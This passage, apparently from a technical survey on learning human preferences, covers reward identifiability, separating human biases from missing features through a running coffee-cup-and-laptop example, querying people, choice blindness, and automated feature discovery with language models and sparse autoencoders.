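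The reward function in these experiments could give any value to any square, so no features were missing. The experiments show how a flexible bias model can hide wrong values, but they don't test whether a designer can tell a bias from a missing feature. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that people have the same bias across tasks, since they may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

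Testing on more new maps might not have exposed the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which the person seeks the lowest score on the opposite reward function, predicts the same actions as the correct explanation on every map. Accurate predictions in a held-out environment therefore support the planner and the reward function only as a pair. To learn about the reward function alone, the designer has to restrict the bias model in advance, as in the cup example, where the habit was assumed not to depend on where the laptop is.

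### Which sets of environments determine the reward

If the designer already has the right bias model, new environments can be enough to determine the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show this for people who plan ahead and choose by the Boltzmann formula. In a single environment, the designer can pick any number v(s) as the long-run value of being in situation s, and then calculate a reward function that produces the observed behaviour:

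r(s,a) = (1/β)·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)·v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in situation s, γ is the discount factor, and T(s′|s,a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations. A world with 100 situations leaves 100 numbers undetermined, because behaviour there does not separate the reward for an action from the value of the situation it leads to.

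A second environment can separate them. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 moves between a kitchen and a garden through a door. One possible reward function gives 0 for staying in the kitchen, 9 for setting off to the garden, −1 for staying in the garden and −10 for setting off to the kitchen. If the door always opens, the person gains 9 by going to the garden and then loses 9 in discounted value, whether they stay there for good or come straight back, so they behave exactly like someone with no preferences.

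Now suppose the door sticks half the time. A person with these rewards still gets 9 for each attempt, even when they fail to leave the kitchen, so trying the door is worth about 8.2 units more than staying put. Someone with no preferences gains nothing from trying. The two people now behave differently, although their rewards haven't changed.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward function, apart from an added constant, if they differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned this condition into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The designer builds a matrix from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors, then finds its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With n situations, the rank must be 2n − 1.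 The two versions of the door give a rank of 3, which is enough for two situations. Rolland and colleagues also tested 100 randomly generated cases with 18 situations and five actions, and all of them reached the required rank of 35.

Passing the rank test is not always enough in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that some systems of equations magnify small errors in the estimated behaviour. If the door sticks only once in 100 tries, the rank is still 3, but the advantage of trying it falls from 8.2 units to 0.09. A designer would need a very large number of observations to detect an advantage that small.

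Some rewards remain undetermined however many environments the designer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for worlds with a variable that no action can affect, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount whatever the person does, so it never influences their choices. It usually doesn't change what a robot should do either. In a simulated grid with wind, the reward function stayed undetermined, but demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to work out the right behaviour under any other pattern.

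Shorter feature lists make the reward function easier to determine. In a simulated firm with 400 possible situations, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to determine the reward. When Rolland and colleagues required the reward to be a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments determined it exactly. But the calculation does not check the feature list, so a designer who had left out something the firm cared about could pass the same test and get precise weights for the wrong features.

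The theorem by Cao and colleagues also suggests a way to detect a wrong bias model. If two environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits the behaviour in both, up to an added constant. If none fits, adding a feature computed from the record cannot help, because the reward function can already give any value to any action in any recorded situation. The error must be in the bias model, in something the data left out, or in the description of what each action does. With 100 situations and five actions, two environments provide 800 independent choice frequencies, while the reward function has only 499 free values once the constant is set aside, which leaves 301 checks on the model.

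Wrong assumptions are much harder to rule out in small problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested this with experts who wanted the same thing but differed in how heavily they discounted the future. With the full set of experts, a reward function could reproduce everyone's behaviour only if the discount factors were correct. With two experts in a toy problem, every pair of discount factors could fit their behaviour, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

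Even a demanding check would miss some biases. For example, in one-off choices, a person who presses the left-hand button out of habit in every environment looks exactly like someone who enjoys pressing it.

### Choosing the next environment

Demonstrations take people's time, so it makes sense to choose environments carefully. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a maze with three goals and patches of lava. An expert who always sees the same maze keeps walking to the nearest goal, so the other two never affect the data. For each available maze, their method finds the best plan given what it has inferred so far, then calculates that plan's expected loss compared with a plan made knowing the true rewards. The expert gives the next demonstration in the maze with the largest expected loss. After three mazes,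 the method had located all the goals and most of the lava.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environment that should add the most information about weights the earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In sets of 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way gave results as good as 100 demonstrations taken from each maze in turn. Some of the mazes chosen most often had no reachable goal. The expert wandered at random in those, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. Villin and colleagues also prove that a reward function can fail in an unfamiliar environment if success there depends on something that can't be learned from any of the available environments. More demonstrations in the same environments do not remove that error.

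Both methods assume that the designer knows how the person errs, and they can lead to bad choices when the designer doesn't. For example, suppose the designer uses the maximum-loss rule and considers the two explanations of the cup trips equally likely. At the original table, the robot expects to lose 0.693 units on the direct route and 0.5 on the long one, so its expected loss is at least 0.5. If the designer removes the laptop or puts it beside the long route, the direct route is best under both explanations and the expected loss is zero. The rule would therefore select more trips at the original table, where both explanations predict the same 80%.

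The rule is sensible for its purpose, because it finds environments where uncertainty about values could make the robot perform worse. But to decide between a missing feature and a bias, the designer needs environments where these explanations predict different behavior from the person, even if both imply the same best action for the robot.

### Changes that still leave the cause unclear

Some biases remain hidden even after a deliberate change. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated users who repeatedly choose among options with unknown success rates and learn from what they think happened. An observer sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 30% and 70% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 65% and 85% of the time. In the simulations,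 classifiers that saw up to 800 choices did no better than guessing at identifying biased users.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose because it depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues made an option the user favoured fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it, while biased users explained the failures away and kept choosing it. After 16 forced failures, the next choice separated the two types almost completely. But the same test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes and always recognises a failure. They also warn that so many consecutive failures would be too disruptive for real users, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for this purpose. Their results come from simulations in which they varied the users' biases and success rates but left no feature out.

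Predictions can fail even when the chooser has no bias and the observer knows what they want. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, and the system has learned this correctly. The developers then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two models of cause and effect match all the existing data but differ about these patients:

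| Model the system might have learned | Treatment 1 succeeds | Treatment 0 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One possible model | 80% | 20% |
| Another possible model | 40% | 80% |

A system that optimises for the best outcome will choose treatment 1 under one model and treatment 0 under the other, and its past behaviour does not show which model it has. Bellot and colleagues write about AI agents, but the same arithmetic applies to a doctor. If a doctor's choices for these patients surprise a designer, the reward function and the bias model may both be right, and the designer may only be missing the doctor's beliefs about the drug. Bellot and colleagues prove that predictions of an agent's choices after a change tend to be more secure when the change sets a variable to a value that was already common in the data.

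Economists often have to make predictions of this kind without being able to test them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. The researchers estimated what car buyers wanted under the existing tax, then calculated how they would behave under other rates. The tax had varied too little in the past for the researchers to check these predictions against data.

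### Errors that move with the laptop

The laptop test relies on a habit staying the same when the laptop moves, but real errors can depend on the setting. When Merker and colleagues asked people to concentrate on one feature in their demonstrations, people became less consistent on the other features. Moving a laptop could also shift someone's attention, and so change their mistakes along with the feature.

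The table compares four explanations of the detour, all of which predict the long route on 80% of the original trips. In the extra test, the cup is empty and the laptop is back beside the direct route.

| Why the person takes the long route | Laptop removed | Laptop beside the long route | Empty cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't want coffee on the laptop | 27% | 3% | 27% |
| They always go that way from habit | 80% | 80% | 80% |
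| They swerve away from laptops from habit | 27% | 3% | 80% |
| They follow a habit only while the table looks familiar | 27% | 27% | 80% |

Removing the laptop separates only the unchanging habit from the other three explanations. A designer who ran only this test would add the laptop feature, and would be wrong if the person was following either of the other habits. Putting the laptop beside the long route helps to identify the habit that lapses at an unfamiliar table. Neither test distinguishes the habit of swerving away from laptops from a real concern for the laptop, because the person would be reacting to the same object in either case.

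The empty cup can distinguish these two explanations because it removes the danger but leaves the laptop in view. However, a person who worries about knocking the laptop over would still go around it with an empty cup. A false belief about the laptop could also produce the same choices as a real concern in all three tests. An extra test can rule out an explanation only if the designer has thought of that explanation and knows what the test leaves unchanged. Mixing the settings in a random order also helps keep practice or tiredness from affecting one setting more than another.

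No published experiment appears to vary missing features and human bias independently. Shah and colleagues varied the bias, but every method they tested could represent the true reward. Bobu and colleagues varied which features their robots' reward functions included, but did not control the errors their participants made.

A suitable experiment could simulate four people: one who only cares about the laptop, one who only has the habit, one with both causes, and one with neither. The researchers would give each repair the same record of trips, move the laptop, and measure both how well the model predicted the person and how much the resulting robot lost. The person with both causes would be the hardest case. If each cause had a strength of 2.386 units, that person would take the long route on 98% of the original trips and on 80% of trips without the laptop. A habit of 2.386 units alone also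 predicts 80%, so a designer who saw only the trips without the laptop would leave out the laptop feature. The robot would then carry coffee past the laptop when someone put it back.

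## Asking the person

Moving the laptop could not show whether someone wants to protect it, swerves away from laptops by habit, or goes round it because of a false belief. The designer can also ask the person whether a feature matters, ask for another demonstration in which the person pays attention to that feature, show them the result and ask whether they would choose the same way again, or give them new information and see whether their choice changes.

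Suppose the cup has a sealed lid that is hard to see. The table shows how three people who usually take the long route would respond if they answered accurately.

| Request | Worries that the arm will knock the laptop | Follows a habit | Wrongly thinks the cup can spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does distance from the laptop matter to you?" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Carry the cup again, thinking about the laptop." | Long route | Direct route | Long route |
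| "Watch the robot go direct. Would you still go round?" | Yes | No | Yes, unless the safe trip reassures them |
| "The cup is sealed. Carry it again." | Long route | Long route | Direct route |

Only telling the person about the lid clearly distinguishes the false belief from the worry about knocking the laptop, and it doesn't reveal a habit. A designer may therefore need to ask more than one question.

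### When a question is worth its cost

When β is 1, a robot that wrongly takes the direct route loses 1.386 units per trip, and one that wrongly takes the long route loses 1. If p is the chance that the laptop matters, the robot's expected loss without asking is the smaller of 1.386p and 1 − p. A fully reliable answer removes that loss, so the answer is worth the same amount.

| Chance that the laptop matters | Better route without asking | Value of a reliable answer, per trip |
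|---|---|---|
| 10% | Direct | 0.139 |
| 42% | Either | 0.581 |
| 50% | Long | 0.500 |
| 90% | Long | 0.100 |

The person's answer is most valuable at a probability of 42%, the threshold where the better repair changes. At even odds it saves 0.5 units per trip, so six trips make up for a question that bothers the person as much as 3 extra metres would. With β at 2, the saving at even odds falls to 0.347. But with a reliable answer, the designer doesn't need to know β, because the long route is better at either value of β for anyone who cares about the laptop.

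Asking saves less when the person's answers are unreliable. If the person answers correctly with probability q, whichever explanation is true, the saving at even odds is 0.5 − 1.193(1 − q). The saving is 0.381 when q is 90% and 0.261 when q is 80%. When q is below about 58%, the robot does better by ignoring the answer and taking the long route.

A plain "yes" also doesn't show how much the laptop matters. Someone who values a clear laptop at half a unit would say yes, but would not want the robot to travel an extra metre for it. "Would you carry the cup a metre further to keep it clear?" is a better question because the person has to weigh the laptop against the extra distance.

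### Showing the task again with attention on one feature

Merker and colleagues built their method around asking the person for new demonstrations. In their model, a feature affects the demonstrations only through its weight multiplied by the person's attention to it. Suppose one person gives laptop distance a weight of 2 but an attention level of only 0.1, while another gives it a weight of 0.2 and full attention. The product is 0.2 for both, so the model predicts identical demonstrations from them even though the first person cares much more about laptop distance.

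The robot decides what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that people actively control should vary little. How little depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who pursued different sets of goals and recorded each feature's variance when the demonstrator pursued it and when they did not. The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features (16 sets for four features).

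For example, suppose the distance from the laptop has a standard deviation of 5 cm when people attend to it and 15 cm when they don't. If the variances follow a chi-squared distribution, as the simulated ones roughly did, ten demonstrations with a standard deviation of 9 cm favour neglect by about 22 to 1, while a standard deviation of 7 cm favours attention by about 8 to 1.

Wide variation can still mean that the person either doesn't care about a feature or isn't paying attention to it. So the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain how to handle and asks for another demonstration that focuses on it. Merker and colleagues describe this as a causal intervention, because the request should change the person's attention but not their values. In the numerical example, the inattentive person's product rises from 0.2 to 2 once they attend fully, while the other person's stays at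 0.2. The robot then gives the original demonstrations more weight for the features people had attended to, and the new ones more weight for the feature it asked about.

This detects neglect, but it would probably miss a steady habit. Someone who always carries the cup round the edge of the table keeps a similar distance from the laptop every time. Because the variance is low, the robot concludes that the person has taught the feature well, so it doesn't ask about it.

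### What happened with twelve people

Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from a laptop in the other. Each participant gave three demonstrations per task under each of three conditions, and the researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations. They measured how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the paths the robot would select, as a fraction of the range across the test paths.

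| What came before the new demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| An explanation naming the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| A general request with no guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot performing the task its own way | −0.016 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both), although the gain was only about 2% of the range. Extra demonstrations without an explanation made the inferred values slightly worse. After watching the robot, participants often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, which suggests that designers may be wrong to expect people to work out the cause from seeing a result.

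The explanation probably helped mainly because the robot could use it to interpret the demonstrations. In the main comparison, the robot applied the attention weighting only in the explanation condition, because that was the only condition in which it had information about what people had been asked to focus on. Without the weighting, the explanation condition scored −0.017, about the same as the other two. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

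People behaved differently after an explanation. They became less consistent on the other features, and the distance they kept from the named object varied much more from person to person, although the average hardly changed. Some took the request to mean they should show a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as they could. A designer who treats distance as a measure of how much people care about the laptop would draw opposite conclusions about these two groups, though both understood that it mattered.

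The study could not show whether the request can reveal that a person doesn't care about a feature. The researchers told participants at the start that all four goals mattered: keeping the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. The explanation also always named the right feature. A participant who didn't care about the laptop might have steered away from it just because the robot had mentioned it, and the weighting would then have treated this politeness as a strong preference. Merker and colleagues sensibly suggest asking whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

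### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same team had people choose between two robot paths instead of giving new demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the features people taught well and resets its estimates for the neglected ones. It then shows the person the pair of paths it expects to learn the most from. In simulation, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, this beat a standard method for choosing questions by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

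Another 12 people answered ten questions for each task. Starting afresh on the neglected feature improved the inferred reward, as did telling people which feature to consider, and doing both helped more than the separate effects combined. Participants rated the comparisons much less physically demanding (3.8) than a separate group had rated the earlier demonstrations (31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly. Again, the researchers told participants the goals and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

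Directing someone's attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, results from directed questions improved at first and then got worse. The answers showed how the person felt about the named feature, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. In the cup example, a designer could first ask about the laptop alone, but would then need to offer a choice that sets the laptop against the extra metre.

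*CRED* (2026) uses counterfactual reasoning and specially designed environments to produce comparison questions. In its study, 25 people answered six questions per task and found these questions less mentally demanding and easier to evaluate. The instructions again defined the correct reward. Assigning goals this way lets researchers measure accuracy, but it removes much of the difficulty of finding out what people want for themselves.

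### Asking about one change at a time

People can find it hard to name a missing feature without help. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a home robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner might blame the coffee table, when the real cause is the mug's material.

Their system asks the owner to demonstrate the task once. It then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as the owner did, such as using a ceramic mug, and shows the robot succeeding in the altered scene. It asks the owner whether the difference should matter. If the owner says no, the system copies the demonstration with other materials and trains the robot to ignore the material.

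Peng and colleagues tested the questions on 20 people with three simulated tasks, collecting 240 responses. People identified the cause of the robot's failure significantly more often after seeing the altered scene (p < 0.001 in each task). They always answered first without the altered scene and then with it, so a second chance to think may explain part of the improvement.

An earlier pilot showed why people needed help choosing the relevant features. Five people tried it without altered scenes to look at, and none picked the right set more often than chance would predict. Two included too many features because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three left some out because they considered only the scene in front of them and didn't imagine, for instance, that the target might be something other than a pan.

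When the changed feature mattered to their assigned goal, people in the main study said so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, training the robot on their answers would teach it to ignore something relevant. People were answering about a goal the researchers had given them, with no habit or temptation involved. The results support showing people a specific contrast, such as the same trip with and without the laptop, but do not measure how well people would recognise their own biases.

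### Teaching a feature that is not on the list

The robot can ask any of these questions only if it has a candidate feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, addresses the case where it has none. When the robot's estimate of β falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it the missing feature by moving its arm away from where that feature is strong.

A single movement provides many comparisons, because each position should show more of the feature than every later one. Movements in the main experiment had 39 positions on average, which gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. The robot trains a small neural network on these with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the strength of the feature in place of the value of an answer. From ten such movements, the robot learned rewards that generalised better than those from a network trained on ten full demonstrations,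 even though the demonstrations contained more positions.

Twelve people then taught features to a simulated arm. The learned features were much closer to those taught by an expert than to random ones. All 12 had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The researchers say they still need to test whether people can teach a concern they have only implicitly, as someone who has just pushed a robot away might have to. They also expect abstract features such as comfort to be hard to demonstrate.

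Asking the person can also mislead the robot if the original push was a mistake. The robot gives the new feature an initial weight of zero, then returns to the push it couldn't explain and adjusts only that feature's weight. If the person pushed the arm out of habit and then taught the robot about the laptop, the robot could wrongly infer that the push was about the laptop. The lesson doesn't prevent this error, because it defines the feature without showing whether the person wants more or less of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classes this kind of teaching as purely supplementary, since it is useful only with another form of feedback.

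*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method so that people could teach every feature from scratch before teaching the task. This approach usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

### Telling the person that the cup is sealed

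Giving someone new information can show that their concern depends on a mistaken belief. Evans and colleagues point out that when people may have false beliefs or biases, more than one set of preferences can often explain a few actions. Correcting one belief and seeing whether the person responds differently rules out one of those explanations.

Suppose the person thinks that passing the laptop carries a 20% chance of a spill, and counts a spill as a loss of 11.93 units. The expected loss is 0.2 × 11.93 = 2.386 units, the amount needed to explain why they take the long route on 80% of trips. The designer then truthfully tells them that the cup is sealed. If they believe it, only the long route's extra metre should affect their choice, and the share of long trips should fall to 27%. If they were following a habit, or feared that the arm would knock the laptop, the share should stay at 80%.

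A fall to 27% means neither of the original repairs was right. The reward function needs a term for coffee on the laptop, and the robot should use its own estimate of the chance of a spill. It will then take the direct route with a sealed cup and the long route with an open one that actually spills 20% of the time. A laptop-distance feature would add an unnecessary metre to every trip with a sealed cup, and attributing the detour to habit would lead the robot to carry open cups past the laptop.

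Intermediate results are harder to interpret. If the person only half believes the designer and now puts the risk at 10%, they should take the long route on 55% of trips. Someone with an equal mixture of habit and fear of spills would also fall to 55% if they fully believed the designer. To help distinguish these cases, the designer could ask how likely the person now thinks a spill is, or let them turn the cup upside down.

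Information can also change behaviour without correcting a belief. The Medicare buyers who received their own predicted costs may have switched plans because they learned something, or because the letter saved them the work of comparing. In the cup example, any interruption might make a person think about a route they had been following automatically. The designer can check this by telling some people an irrelevant fact, such as where the cup was made, and seeing whether they change route too.

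### Asking before temptation arises

When people are likely to give in to temptation, their answers can depend on when they are asked. Someone at the door of a donut shop may sincerely say they want a donut, even though that morning they had hoped to avoid one. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies an economic model in which people first choose a menu and later, when temptation may affect them, choose an item from it. She shows that a system that ignores temptation cannot recover the earlier preferences from what people finally consume.

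It can learn them by asking people to compare menus in advance. As with the detour round the donut shop, if Alice chooses a street with only the vegetarian café over one that also has the shop, she probably expects that the shop would tempt her and wants to avoid that.

Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, but Milli's method needs far fewer comparisons than ranking them all would. The number grows in proportion to n² log n for n items, or n log n if an approximate answer is enough. The method assumes that people foresee their own temptation. Someone who wrongly expects to walk past the shop would see no need for the shorter menu, so their answer wouldn't reveal the temptation.

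### Reasons for choices people did not make

Any method that relies on people's explanations has to deal with choice blindness, their frequent failure to notice when someone has switched the result of their choice. In the first experiment, participants looked at 15 pairs of faces and picked the more attractive one in each. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that participants noticed only 13% of these swaps. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70% were still undetected after the experiment, and some participants explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

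*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* cites replications of the effect beyond faces, with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. Reading the explanations carefully may not expose the invented ones. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional people's reasons were for real and swapped choices.

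*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applied the experiment to the kind of ratings developers use to train chatbots. Fifty online raters compared pairs of AI answers, and the researchers swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine raters missed all four swaps, so at least 156 of the 200 swaps went unnoticed. Standard training has no later step to correct the resulting labels.

Some of the explanations still contained useful information. Raters who missed a swap sometimes gave reasons that matched their original answer, which suggests they remembered something about it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they can detect a swap without saying so. *Aligning to Illusions* argues that this makes no difference to a system that records only which answer the rater accepted. But it matters to a developer who also collects reasons, because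 a mismatch between the reason and the recorded choice is worth checking.

These experiments show that people can sincerely justify a choice they never made, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason caused the choice. They don't show that most reasons people give for real choices are false, and someone may defend a valued laptop more firmly than a preference between two strangers' faces.

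### Checking an answer against later choices

Because people can invent reasons for what they do, a "yes" is weaker evidence than a "no". Suppose that everyone who cares about the laptop says so, but 80% of people who go round by habit also name it when asked. Starting from even odds, a "yes" raises the chance that the laptop matters to only 1/1.8, or 56%, while a "no" rules that out. Asking then saves an average of only 0.1 units per trip, compared with 0.5 if the answer were reliable.

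The designer can treat the "yes" as a prediction and test it by putting the laptop beside the long route. A person who cares about the laptop should then take the direct route on 97% of trips, while a person following a fixed habit should take it on only 20%. If the person takes the direct route, the chance that the laptop matters to them rises from 56% to 86%. If they take the long route despite their answer, that chance falls to 5%.

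Asking again on another day, in different words, helps to identify opinions that people form on the spot. It is less useful for catching an invented reason that the person has come to believe, because they will repeat it with confidence. It also helps to ask about a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a lamp. If people are as likely to say that the lamp affected their route as that the laptop did, their answers are very weak evidence about the laptop's effect.

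A company could use the two training benches to measure how often people invent a reason in this setting. Once both groups were working at the same table, it would ask them whether the laptop affects their route. Because people were assigned to the benches at random, real concern for the laptop should be equally common in both groups. If 30% of those from the open bench say yes and 70% of those from the bench with the pillar do, the extra 40 percentage points represent people who learned a habit and now give the laptop as the reason for it.

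## Testing candidate features directly

When someone says they went around because of the laptop, they have given the designer a candidate feature. Designers can also find candidates by looking at a model's errors, a language model's suggestions or thousands of ratings. A feature probe is any test of a named candidate, and different probes support different claims.

| Claim | What supports it | What remains open |
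|---|---|---|
| The model represents the laptop's distance | A simple classifier can recover the distance from the model's internal numbers | Whether the model uses it, and whether people respond to it |
| The distance predicts people's choices | Adding it improves predictions for new situations and new people | Whether people want to keep clear of laptops |
| People value keeping clear of laptops | Their choices change as that value predicts when the danger or their beliefs change | Any bias that would respond in the same way |

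Only the last claim justifies adding the feature to the reward function. Moving the laptop and questioning the person bear on that claim, while statistical tests and tests of a model's internals mostly bear on the other two.

### Lining up a model's errors with a feature

In residual analysis, the designer fits the current model, subtracts its predictions from what people did, and checks whether the differences (the residuals) vary with a candidate feature. In this invented example, a person makes 100 trips at each of four tables, and the current model's only feature is length.

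| Table | Extra length of the long route | Laptop by the direct route | Lamp by the direct route | Long trips | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | Yes | Yes | 80% | 45% | +35 |
| 2 | 2 m | Yes | No | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| 3 | 1 m | No | No | 27% | 45% | −18 |
| 4 | 2 m | No | Yes | 12% | 40% | −28 |

The person takes the long route more often than predicted at both tables with a laptop, and less often at the other two. There is no such pattern for the lamp. The average residual is about +4 points at tables with a lamp and +1 at tables without one. Adding the laptop as a feature makes the model fit all four tables and corrects the weight on length from 0.20 to 1 per metre.

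Under the Boltzmann formula, the residuals show how quickly a candidate would improve the fit. If the designer gives the candidate a small weight, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole record) changes at the rate

Σ φᵢ × (observedᵢ − predictedᵢ)

where φᵢ is the candidate's value on trip i. For the laptop, this sum is 35 + 20 = 55 trips, and for the lamp it is 35 − 28 = 7. Residual analysis is therefore a quick way of asking whether a feature would improve the fit.

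An error-prone habit can pass the same test. Suppose pillars once blocked the direct routes at tables 1 and 2, and the person still walks around the spots where they stood. A column for old pillars would match the laptop column exactly and explain the residuals just as well. A fifth table with a laptop but no old pillar could distinguish the two explanations, but it would not show whether the person swerves away from laptops only out of habit.

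### Finding patterns in very large records

With millions of choices, the largest residuals are often just noise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, show that

average squared residual = average squared error of the model + variance of the noise

Their solution is to train a flexible neural network on the same data and compare the simple model's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw choices. Once the network has enough data, the differences between the two sets of predictions are a better guide to the simple model's real errors.

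They tried this on 15.2 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks which pedestrians a driverless car should spare. Their simple model had 22 parameters and the network had over three thousand. The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which more than 99% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The simple model predicted the opposite, and the network's prediction was roughly the same, so the error probably wasn't in the simple model. The smoothed residuals revealed that the simple model was missing differences between the two groups of pedestrians, such as age and sex. Adding these closed much of the gap between the simple model and the network.

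Agrawal and colleagues then ran preregistered experiments, for which researchers state their predictions in advance, and confirmed three of the effects they had found. Preregistration protects well against patterns that arise by chance, but it does not show whether someone whose choices depend on a pedestrian's sex would defend that on reflection. Smoothing removes unpredictable errors, but a systematic bias is as predictable as a value, so it stays in the smoothed residuals.

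More recently, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. They used Centaur, a large model trained to predict human behaviour, to find gaps in a simple model of people's decisions. They then used a language model to revise the simple model. The revised models predicted people's choices about as well as the noise in the data allowed. A designer could use this method to improve either the reward function or the bias model, but would still have to decide which one each revision belongs to.

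### Language models that suggest features

A language model can suggest a feature that a robot has missed when given the robot's path and the person's. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ALGAE that does this. The robot starts with one feature, distance to the goal. It fits the feature's weight to the demonstrations and works out the best path under the resulting reward function. If that path differs from the demonstration, the system gives both to the language model GPT-4o and asks for one feature that explains the difference. GPT-4o also writes code to measure the feature. The robot adds the feature to its list, refits the weights and repeats these steps until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

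The researchers tested the learned reward functions in simulated scenes, some with irrelevant objects such as a ball. The table gives the results after they moved the goal, on a scale where 0 is the worst path and 1 is the best.

| What the demonstration showed | ALGAE | Language model lists features without seeing the paths | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a stove | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
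| Keep a cup away from a laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Keep the cup away from a person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Without the contrast between the two paths, the language model tended to propose many irrelevant features. A version in which the language model also guessed the weights scored 0.67 on keeping away from a person, about the same as ALGAE. ALGAE's lead over that version was larger on a real robot in a cluttered room.

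These results show that the method can find a feature when one is missing. But the robot-arm prompt states that the demonstration is correct and the robot's path is incorrect, which rules out human error before the search begins. If someone went round a table out of habit, GPT-4o would probably still name the laptop, because it is the most plausible reason it can see. None of the experiments tested a demonstrator with a systematic bias. A safer prompt would also ask GPT-4o for a plausible mistake that could produce the same path and a situation in which the two explanations predict different choices.

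The simulations also relied on the true list of features, which a designer would lack. Peng and colleagues used it to compare the two paths and decide when to stop adding features. They suggest that a person could make this judgement instead. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system in which the language model generates a question for the person when its estimate is uncertain.

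### Features found in ratings

Chatbot ratings come in such numbers that nobody can compare the answers one pair at a time. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched them with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that re-describes a long list of numbers using only a few active features, each of which a person can often recognise. Their method has three steps:

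1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active for each pair.
2. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. Another language model uses the description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels match its activity significantly.
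3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

Across seven datasets, these features predicted ratings with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A reward model trained on the same ratings scored 0.766. A handful of readable features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

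Movva and colleagues also checked the features against reasons that raters had written, which the autoencoder never saw. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that the rater's reason matched at least one of the active features. It still found a match in 33.3% of pairs when the researchers substituted four random inactive features. Many of the reasons are evidently vague enough to match almost anything, so the evidence for the features is the difference of 27 percentage points. Three outside machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted ratings, and rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

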